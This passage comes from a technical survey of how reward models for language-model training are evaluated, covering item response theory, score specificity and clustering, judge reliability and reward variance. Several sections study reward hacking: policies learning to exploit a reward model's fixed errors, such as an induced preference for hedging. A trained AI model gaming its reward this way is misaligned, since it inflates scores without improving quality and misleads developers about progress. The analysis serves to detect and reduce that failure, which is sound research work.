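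Such an analysis can even show that a benchmark is invalid. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) looked at a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal another animal fears. The items fell into three groups that matched the answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' results depended on which animals they tended to name as well as on their skill at deduction. A similar analysis of a preference benchmark might show that response length separates the items better than subject matter does.

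A clean set of factors doesn't show that any of them matters for training. The factors may also just reflect the size of the language model. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities factor models extract often do. To learn which ability predicts policy quality, researchers still need to train policies, with a separate training run for each data point. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy depends on both, so no list of the reward model's abilities can capture it.

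#### Do better items help?

Replacing the items can make a benchmark more valid, because it changes the table of responses. CARB, the cultural benchmark, still reports plain accuracy, so its predictive power probably comes from its questions and labels. Item response theory can help in designing the new set of items, for instance by showing how many it needs and how hard they should be.

Keeping only the existing items that predict policy quality across the 17 reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment would mostly select items that correlate with it by chance. At that sample size, an item unrelated to policy quality has a 5% chance of showing a correlation beyond ±0.48. Among 1,824 unrelated items, about 91 would pass this test (own calculation), and a benchmark built from them would probably fail to predict policy quality for the next set of reward models.

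Spagliardi and colleagues stress that item parameters also depend on which models are tested. Items that separate a broad mix of models may not separate the few good reward models a developer is choosing between. Similarly, the items have to use responses from the policy to test a reward model on the distinctions it will have to make in training.

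## Telling apart the responses a policy actually produces

During training, a reward model's scores have to separate responses from one policy. These responses are usually much closer in quality than the good and bad responses in a benchmark.

### How much a score reveals about quality

Suppose a response has true quality q and the reward model gives it the score

r = g(q) + e.

The function g describes how the average score rises with quality. The error e is specific to each response and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. It might be a bonus for length or a penalty for an unusual phrase.

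If the errors follow a normal distribution and s is the same at every quality level, the log-likelihood of q after one score is, up to a constant,

−(r − g(q))² / (2s²).

Its derivative with respect to q is (r − g(q)) · g′(q) / s². As with test items, information is the variance of this derivative at the true value. Since r − g(q) is just the error, with variance s², the result is

I(q) = g′(q)² / s²

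Applying standard results, we get a standard error of approximately 1/√I, or s / g′(q), for a quality estimate from one score. Here I is the Fisher information, s is the standard deviation of the score's error, and g′(q) is the slope of the expected score at quality q. A reward model is therefore precise where its scores rise steeply with quality and its errors are small.

Multiplying all scores by ten makes the slope ten times steeper and the errors ten times larger, so the information stays the same. It can therefore be used to compare reward models that use different scales.

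### The same reward model at 75% and 58%

A reward model with a slope of 0.5 and s = 1 has information of 0.25 and a standard error of 2. Its pair accuracy depends on which responses it compares.

Let quality follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and draw two responses at random. The correlation between their difference in quality and their difference in score is

ρ = g′σ_q / √(g′²σ_q² + s²).

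This correlation is the square root of the d in Wen and colleagues' calculation, so the same formula applies:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves the underlying identity, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits to Greiner's 1909 work.

On a benchmark with responses from many language models, σ_q might be 2, which gives a ρ of 0.71 and an accuracy of 75%. If the responses all come from one policy and σ_q is only 0.5, ρ is 0.24 and accuracy is 58%. The reward model is equally precise in both cases, but the policy's responses are harder to tell apart.

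The formula can also be written as

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ_q / SE) / π,

where SE is the standard error (own derivation). Accuracy is 75% when the spread of quality equals the standard error. To reach 75% on this policy, the standard error would have to fall from 2 to 0.5, which takes sixteen times as much information.

A narrower spread lowers every reward model's accuracy, but if each model's information is constant across quality levels, their order stays the same and the benchmark would still pick the right one. The order can change when information varies with quality. For example, let the average score be g(q) = 4σ(q), where σ is the logistic function, so the curve flattens for very good responses. With s = 1 and a policy whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the approximate values are as follows (own calculation).

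| Average quality of the policy's responses | Slope | Information | Standard error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 14 | 51% |

A second reward model with a constant slope of 0.5 would score 58% at all three levels. The first model is better than the second for training a weak policy but worse for training a strong one, so the better choice can change as a policy improves during training.

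Errors can also be larger for some kinds of response than for others. A reward model may have been trained on many responses in one model family's style and few in another's, so s could differ between two policies of the same quality. This might help explain why the off-policy reward models of Malik and colleagues scored well on RewardBench 2 but did badly under PPO, although nobody has measured s for them. Accuracy on on-policy pairs can reveal this problem, and Razin and colleagues report it separately from off-policy accuracy.

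On-policy accuracy is hard to measure because responses that are hard for the reward model to tell apart are hard for labellers too. If the labels are right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the reward model's, a true accuracy of 58% will be measured as about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence level, distinguishing that from guessing would take about 940 pairs, compared with 150 if the labels were perfect (own calculation). Telling two decent reward models apart would take far more pairs.

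### Why the error does not average out

Random noise in a reward would slow training without misdirecting it. If the reward model's error varied randomly each time it scored a response, positive and negative errors would be equally common, and their effect on the policy would shrink with more samples.

A typical reward model gives the same response the same score, with the same error, every time. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, point out that the error is therefore a function of the prompt and the response, which a policy can learn. Similar responses tend to have similar errors, so a policy can raise its score by writing more responses of the kind the reward model overrates.

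Suppose the reward model with a slope of 0.5 has an error of +1 for responses with hedging words such as "possibly" and −1 for all others, and that the policy hedges half the time, regardless of quality. Switching from a plain response to a hedged one then raises the score by two points, as much as four units of quality would, which is eight times the standard deviation of this policy's quality. Policy-gradient training will make hedging more common, and larger batches will only make the policy learn it more reliably.

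Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. They trained reward models on two kinds of response pairs. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct and the label favoured the one that hedged. Policies trained on these reward models first became better at following instructions, then got worse as training continued. With the 20% mixture, hedging came to dominate the responses. One policy's answer to a riddle included the words "possibly a nightclub but likely a casino".

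The information formula describes only how well a reward model separates the responses that the policy writes now. As training shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, the model's errors no longer average zero.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

A reward model's errors can be especially harmful when several responses are equally good. Any difference between their scores is then entirely error, but the policy update still favours the highest-scoring one. Most benchmarks can't detect this problem because one response in every comparison is better than the rest.

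Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the responses to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, since people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences. They then define two properties of a reward model:

- **Discriminative ability** is the chance that it scores a better response above a worse one.
- **Specificity** is the chance that it gives two equally good responses the same score.

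Continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so both definitions include a tolerance ε. A better response must score more than ε above a worse one, and two scores count as the same if they are at most ε apart.

With a tolerance of zero, pair accuracy is a weighted sum of the two:

accuracy = discriminative ability · P(one response is better) + specificity · P(both are equally good).

Suppose 40% of a policy's response pairs are equally good. A reward model that orders all the other pairs correctly but never gives equal scores has an accuracy of 60% by this formula, compared with 100% on a benchmark without ties.

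The team illustrates the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight answers are correct, because the singles and doubles champions all count. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score is lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, a wrong answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, the team measures the model's discriminative ability as 83.3% and its specificity as 25%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, gets 58.3% and 18.7% with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale.

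Even a reward model that never misorders a pair can have this fault. In the team's simplest model, neighbouring quality classes are one step apart and errors are spread evenly up to half a step in either direction. The scores of different classes never overlap, so the order is always right. With a tolerance of ε steps, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Raising the tolerance increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and their average never exceeds 5/6. But if there are only two classes, a single threshold halfway between them makes both measures perfect.

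#### Results on the Ties questions

The team measured both properties on the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. They treated all correct answers to a question as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. The tolerance was 10% of each prompt's score spread.

Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% but a specificity of only 42.4%. The other three reward models had discriminative abilities of 93.3% to 98.1% and specificities of 35.4% to 45.2%.

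Treating all wrong answers as equally bad probably makes specificity look worse than it is. One wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another, and it is then correct for a reward model to score it higher. The low figures also depend on the 10% tolerance, although the team chose that value because it gave the unmodified scores their best average in most settings.

### Merging scores into clusters

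Viswanathan and colleagues propose to merge scores that are too close to distinguish. Their method works on any reward model that is a neural network and needs no retraining:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The reward model scores every response four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The variation between these scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
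3. For each pair of responses, the method computes the probability that their scores differ by less than a margin Δ, on the assumption that the uncertainty is normally distributed.
4. It groups the responses so that this probability exceeds a set minimum for every pair in a cluster.
5. All responses in a cluster get the same reward, a whole number given by the cluster's rank.

The team used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and the minimum probability. For the two Skywork models, Δ was 10 points and the minimum probability was 80%. The extra scoring made GRPO training about 15% slower.

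The next table shows the results on the Ties questions. The official score is the one that RewardBench 2 uses for this domain.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw and clustered | Specificity, raw and clustered | Official score, raw and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 97.4% | 42.4%, 52.5% | 80.2, 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 96.0% | 45.2%, 50.4% | 71.4, 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0%, 82.6% | 41.4%, 78.5% | 67.7, 45.1 |
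| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 85.4% | 35.4%, 56.0% | 49.4, 43.7 |

In all four cases, clustering raised specificity, lowered discriminative ability, and raised the average of the two. It also lowered the official score each time, so a developer who relied on that score would reject the method. Averaging the four dropout scores, a common remedy for noisy predictions, didn't raise specificity in any of the four cases. This makes sense if most of the error is a fixed property of the reward model.

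#### How losing information can help

Merging scores can never add information about quality, so any benefit in training must come from how the scores affect the policy.

The team's analysis of normally distributed errors suggests an answer. Suppose there are two quality classes, and the gap between their average scores is twice the standard deviation of the errors. (This signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the information defined above, with quality counted in classes.) The raw scores rank a better response above a worse one 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. With a threshold halfway between the classes, these figures fall to 71% and 2.5%, and the remaining 27% of pairs are ties (own calculation from the team's formulas). The threshold turns some correct rankings into ties, but it also removes more than two thirds of the incorrect ones. It gives equal rewards to 73% of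 pairs of equally good responses, which the raw scores almost never do.

Using GRPO may increase the benefit of clustering, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns even tiny reward differences between equally good responses into full-sized updates. If all the responses fall into one cluster, every advantage is zero. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and might gain less from clustering, but the team didn't test it.

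#### Effects on trained policies

In the hedging experiment, policies trained on clustered scores kept their ability to follow instructions and hedged much less. A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture.

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four reward models above, using prompts from a mixture of mathematics problems, precise instructions and real conversations. For each reward model they used two strengths of KL penalty, with three training runs for each combination. They tested the policies on three benchmarks, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering led to better results in 10 of them by the team's criterion, based on the standard deviation across runs. None of the other 14 was significantly worse.

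The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show where the gains come from. The policy scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty, raw and clustered | Strong KL penalty, raw and clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0, 49.6 | 51.9, 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1, 47.8 | 51.6, 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5, 45.9 | 48.5, 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1, 38.0 | 20.8, 45.1 |

Clustering produced large gains with ArmoRM and with GRM under a weak penalty. In these cases, training on raw scores had made the policy worse, and clustering prevented most of that damage but did not improve the policy beyond its starting point. Clustering made little difference with Skywork V1, whose raw scores already trained the policy well.

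"None significantly worse" is also a weaker result than it sounds. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4. One of the three runs had collapsed into answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3, too large for the drop to count as significant. The team saw the same failure with raw scores, so clustering may not have caused it, but three runs are too few to tell. The 24 comparisons also aren't independent, because they come from eight pairs of training conditions.

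All the policies started from one base model, and GRPO was the only training algorithm. In that setting, the experiments support clustering as protection against poor reward models. They don't establish that specificity predicts policy quality better than accuracy does, and four reward models are too few to show whether specificity or discriminative ability is the better predictor. With raw scores, the reward models' order by specificity matches their order on MATH under the weak penalty, and their order by discriminative ability matches their order on MATH under the strong penalty. The two orders differ only in which Skywork model comes first.

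Viswanathan and colleagues also argue that variance in the scores is useful only when it reflects differences in quality. This distinction matters for how fast a policy learns.

### Estimating the error of language-model judges

Estimating the slope g′ and the error s requires several judgements of the same response, and the part those judgements share serves as a proxy for true quality. Three recent studies collect such judgements from language models, but none trained a policy on the judgements.

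#### Different wordings of the prompt

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the graded response model to ratings from seven judges under four versions of the same prompt. The chance that prompt version p gives response j a rating of at least k is

P(Y_pj ≥ k) = σ(α_p(θ_j − β_pk)).

Here θ_j is the quality of the response, α_p is the discrimination of the prompt version, and β_pk is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes more likely than not. All versions share θ_j, so the model can separate differences in quality from the effects of prompt wording.

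The team computed marginal reliability and prompt consistency for every judge. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error, and they accepted values of at least 0.70. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality within each rating level varies between versions of the prompt, and they accepted a variation of up to 10%.

No judge met both standards on all criteria. On HelpSteer-2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, GPT-4o passed on helpfulness with a reliability of 0.84 and a variation of 8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed, with a reliability of 0.67 and a variation of 30%. All seven judges fell short on the coherence of those responses, with reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.68.

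The judges rated the naturalness of dialogue more reliably on a finer scale. Reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three levels and from 0.91 to 0.95 with five, but seven levels brought no consistent further gain. This analysis counts a judge's consistent biases as quality, so a finer scale can raise reliability by recording those biases in more detail. The gain therefore may not conflict with the finding that coarser rewards can make better policies.

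The study's image results show that judges can be reliable without being valid. Their reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on most text tasks, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. On text, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5.

#### Different judges

Another option is to ask several language models about the same pair of responses. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model the log-odds that judge j prefers the first response in pair i as

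a_j · q_i + b_j + effects of the judging conditions + error.

The preference q_i is common to all judges, and b_j is judge j's general leaning towards one side. The discrimination a_j is how strongly judge j responds to the shared preference. This is the model r = g(q) + e with a separate slope for each judge, so judge j's information about q_i is a_j² divided by its error variance (own derivation). The judging conditions include the order of the two responses and, on two of the benchmarks, how strict the instructions are.

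Ba and colleagues use the fitted model to compute a risk score for each majority verdict. The score is high when the panel has no clear preference, when individual judges contradict what the others' answers would predict, or when changes in the judging conditions shift the result. Fitting the model requires no correct labels.

On the five benchmarks used to test the score, the judges' majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. On data from Chatbot Arena, the majority of up to 17 judges disagreed with the human vote 34% of the time. The error rate was 19.5% among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores. Selecting half of the verdicts by a simpler measure, the entropy of the panel's average probability, gave an error rate of 22.9%.

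The judges sometimes all made the same error. In one Chatbot Arena item, all of them chose the response that people had rejected, and the only sign of a problem was sensitivity to response order. Averaging over many judges can't remove an error they share, so a policy trained on such a panel's reward could learn to exploit that error, just as it could exploit an error in a single reward model.

#### Where people and models find judging hard

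*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compares the errors of language models with those of people. It fits one many-facet Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 language models. For each summary and criterion, it then measures how far the ratings were from the corresponding Rasch model's predictions.

Expert raters' estimates of quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with those of the larger language models, but the correlation between the sizes of the two groups' deviations was only 0.09. Language models deviated most on factual consistency with the source article, while people had more trouble with coherence. Disagreement among human labellers is therefore a poor guide to where a language-model judge will make errors.

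### Item response theory in the reward itself

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained policies using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. GPT-5.5 judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. But depending on the dataset and the policy, 52% to 81% of the criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group, so they didn't help to tell that policy's responses apart.

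The team treats each criterion as a test item and the response as the test-taker. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts the item's difficulty b and discrimination a. The chance that a response of quality z meets the criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, combined with a normal prior. As the policy changes, the method updates the network using the latest verdicts.

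The team proves that no single score computed from the verdicts can have a higher ratio of squared slope to variance than the total information of the criteria. If the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights reaches this limit at every quality level, because the best weights depend on how strong the policy is.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, training on the new reward raised the share of criteria that responses met by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with ordinary rubric points, averaged over four datasets. On the hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. With two other policies, however, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points.

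Each condition had only one training run, so a 1.7-point gap could be partly due to chance. The near-identical reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment produced policies 0.8 and 1.3 points apart, though on other tasks. The main outcome and the reward are also both based on rubric verdicts, so they are not independent. On two outside benchmarks, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Estimating discrimination seems to contribute little. When the team predicted one verdict from the others, the full model scored 79.5% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, and a version with equal discriminations scored 79.4%.

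The efficiency gains are clearer. The method can judge the most informative criteria first, as in an adaptive test. With only half the criteria, the trained policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower when it used a random half of the criteria. In medicine and science, the adaptive version cut the time for each training step by 24% to 29%.

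The team also tested how sensitive the reward is to wrong verdicts by flipping some verdicts and comparing the resulting advantages with the original ones. When the errors affected only some of the criteria, advantages from the item response reward stayed closer to their original values than those from a plain count of criteria met. When the judge was too lenient towards responses of a certain length on every criterion, the plain count did slightly better.

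## Reward variance and how fast a policy learns

A reward model can rank every pair of a policy's responses correctly and still improve the policy very slowly, because the size of each update depends on the gaps between the scores. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also look at reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy writes for one prompt:

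Var[r] = E over y ~ π(·|x) [ (r(x,y) − r̄(x))² ],

where r̄(x) is the policy's mean score on prompt x. This equals half the mean squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses:

Var[r] = ½ · E over y, y′ ~ π(·|x) [ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))² ].

Reward variance depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which don't affect pair accuracy as long as their signs stay the same. The imaginary Even and Squeezed reward models from the first section both order the same four responses perfectly. If the policy generates the four responses equally often, the reward variance is 1.25 with the Even scores and 0.000125 with the Squeezed ones.

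Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to one response and 0 to all others. If the policy writes that response with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so comparing variance between reward models makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

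### Why small gaps slow learning

For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

E over y ~ π(·|x) [ (r(x,y) − r̄(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x) ].

Each response's contribution to the policy gradient is multiplied by the difference between its score and the mean score. If all the scores are close to the mean, the gradient is close to zero, however well the reward model ranks the responses. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the gradient's length is at most √Var[r] times a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards.

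A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly during training. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small when the variance is low. Their first theorem states that the time a policy needs to raise its mean reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

constant · V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem holds for gains in any reward, including the ground truth. If the variance falls by a factor of eight, the minimum time doubles. If it falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time rises tenfold.

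This is only a lower bound on the time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. It is also too loose to predict how long a training run will take, because the constant has 8L² in its denominator, where L is the maximum response length in tokens. For 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2.1 million.

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *MMR1* that the expected gain from one update is at least proportional to the reward variance. But the proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least c · Var[r] for some positive c, which is close to assuming the result. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, the guaranteed value of c is only about as large as the probability of the rarest response (own derivation). The proven gain is also in the reward used in training, which may differ from quality.

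Measurements from training runs support this mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained language models as agents and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew with each step up in variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same size, so these two terms dominated the update on low-variance prompts. When the team dropped such prompts from training, performance improved on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks.

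### Perfect accuracy with slow learning

Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems about what this means for choosing a reward model. In the first, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model and a very inaccurate one, and show that the policy can learn much faster from the inaccurate one.

The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 1/T, where T can be any large number. Its reward variance is at most 1/T², and the time the policy needs for a given gain in ground truth reward grows in proportion to T. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others low scores, which rank them in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The policy still learns to write the good response quickly, in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is its initial probability of writing that response.

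The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. For best-of-N selection, however, Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one.

Multiplying the squeezed scores by T would undo the damage in this example. A reward model is harder to repair if its only high score goes to a response the policy almost never writes. It gives all the policy's usual responses the same score, and training will almost never sample the one with the higher score.

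The last theorem uses such reward models to show that different policies need different ones. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good responses. One reward model gives +1 to y₁ and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for y₂. If a policy writes y₁ 20% of the time and y₂ once in a million times, the reward variance is 0.64 with the first model and 0.000004 with the second. If the two probabilities are swapped, so are the variances. Both policies can start with the same average quality, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both. Checking whether this explains the poor PPO results of Malik and colleagues' off-policy reward models would require measuring their reward variance on the policy they were used to train.

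All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The first theorem applies to ordinary language models, but the last two also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each possible response. In a language model, making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely.

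### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with each of six reward models. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained five of the reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses. These five differed in the share of prompts whose pair was written by the policy itself, which ranged from 100% to 0%. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by other language models. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt.

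The team divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of that model's total score variance that lies within prompts. For ArmoRM, about three quarters of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy choose between responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
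|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt and three runs for each reward model. Training on the compressed ArmoRM raised the ground truth reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

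This advantage did not last, because the ground truth reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could later fall, which is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. With accurate reward models, the policy also usually moved less from its starting point for the same gain in ground truth reward. High variance therefore matters most when training is short.

The next table gives Pearson's correlation between properties of the six reward models and the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy, measured on both kinds of pairs. The first row is the main experiment, and the other rows are variations with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

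| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Policy first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Different ground truth model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Different scaling of the scores | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

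The correlation for reward variance is by far the highest in the main experiment. With six reward models, the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.834 and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.507 (own calculation). The combined measure was more consistent across experiments, with a correlation of at least 0.73 in four of the five. In the other experiment, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance was unlikely to predict anything.

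The main experiment also can't separate variance from on-policy accuracy without the compressed model, a sixth reward model that the team built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained reward models, the two properties have a correlation of 0.999 (own calculation), so they predict the outcome equally well. On-policy accuracy correlates negatively with the outcome only when the compressed model is included. That model proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can have low variance, but it doesn't show how often developers will encounter one.

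The compressed model is also an unusual case of low variance. Its scores hardly differ on half of the training prompts, so the policy gets almost no guidance there. On the rest, it gives ArmoRM's ordinary scores. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of compressed prompts or the factor of 0.001 did not change the trends much.

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the trends in preliminary experiments, though one might expect it to speed up learning. Razin and colleagues suggest that the noise in the estimated gradient grows along with the signal. The optimiser probably matters too. They used Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its gradients, so a constant factor on the rewards largely cancels out. The factor's main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. The theory assumes plain gradient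 steps, where the factor would have its full effect.

### Public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models, each to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models' RewardBench scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. These reward models were not built to demonstrate the effect of variance, so they are a fairer test of what predicts the outcome in practice.

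The table shows which reward model produced the largest gain in ground truth reward for each policy, and how three properties of the reward models correlated with that gain (own calculations from the published results). "Instruct" marks policies that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

| Policy | Best reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
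| Pythia-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | −0.56 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The best reward model differs between policies, as the last theorem predicts, although some of the margins between reward models are tiny. On Pythia-1B, the gain was 0.176 with the best reward model and 0.173 with RM-Tulu-V2-8B. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-1B, where the gain was 0.320 with RM-Tulu-V2-8B and at most 0.280 with any other reward model.

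For all six policies, on-policy accuracy has a higher correlation with the gain than reward variance does. Even the RewardBench score has a higher correlation than variance for five of them. Each correlation rests on only four reward models, and one weak model, RM-Gemma-2B, strongly influences all of them. Still, these results give no reason to prefer a reward model just for its higher variance.

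They don't refute the theory either, because none of the four had very low variance. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the variances ranged only from 0.249 to 0.320. By the first theorem, that difference would change the minimum training time by less than 10% (own calculation). Reward variance may be more useful for ruling out reward models that barely separate a policy's responses than for ranking the rest.

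For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance, the lowest on-policy accuracy, and the largest gain in its own score. When the policy was Llama-3.2-3B, RM-Gemma-2B's score rose by 0.870, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's rose by 0.418. But the ground truth reward rose less with RM-Gemma-2B (0.243) than with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (0.272).

### Variance from quality and variance from error

RM-Gemma-2B shows the weakness of variance as a measure of a reward model. Scores can differ because the responses differ in quality or because the reward model makes errors, and the variance includes both. In the earlier model of a score, with slope g′ and an error of standard deviation s, it splits into

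Var[r] = g′² · σ_q² + s²,

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses. The first term is signal and the second is error.

If an update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, then for a small step the mean of any property of the responses changes in proportion to that property's covariance with the score (own derivation). The mean score therefore rises in proportion to its own variance, Var[r]. Mean quality rises in proportion to g′ · σ_q², which doesn't include the error.

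The table compares two reward models on a policy with σ_q = 0.5 (own calculation).

| | Slope 1, error 0.5 | Slope 0.5, error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Variance from error | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Reward variance | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| On-policy accuracy | 75% | 58% |
| Relative rise in the mean score | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Relative rise in mean quality | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With the second reward model, the score rises twice as fast as with the first, but quality improves only half as fast. A developer who chose by reward variance, or by how fast the reward rises during training, would wrongly pick the second model.

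This simple model doesn't explain everything in the Pythia experiments. If we apply it to the published variances and on-policy accuracies, training on ArmoRM itself should have raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on any of the five imperfect reward models (own calculation), but it didn't in the first couple of epochs. Some errors may therefore speed up learning in ways that the simple model leaves out. The inaccurate reward model in the theorem is an extreme example, since it makes the policy learn quickly by exaggerating the score of one good response.

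*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops this idea by arguing that pair accuracy wrongly treats all misordered pairs as equally harmful, although some errors do no harm to policy-gradient training and others help it. It proposes versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each wrong ranking is. These usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the results of training Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

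### When training divides by the standard deviation

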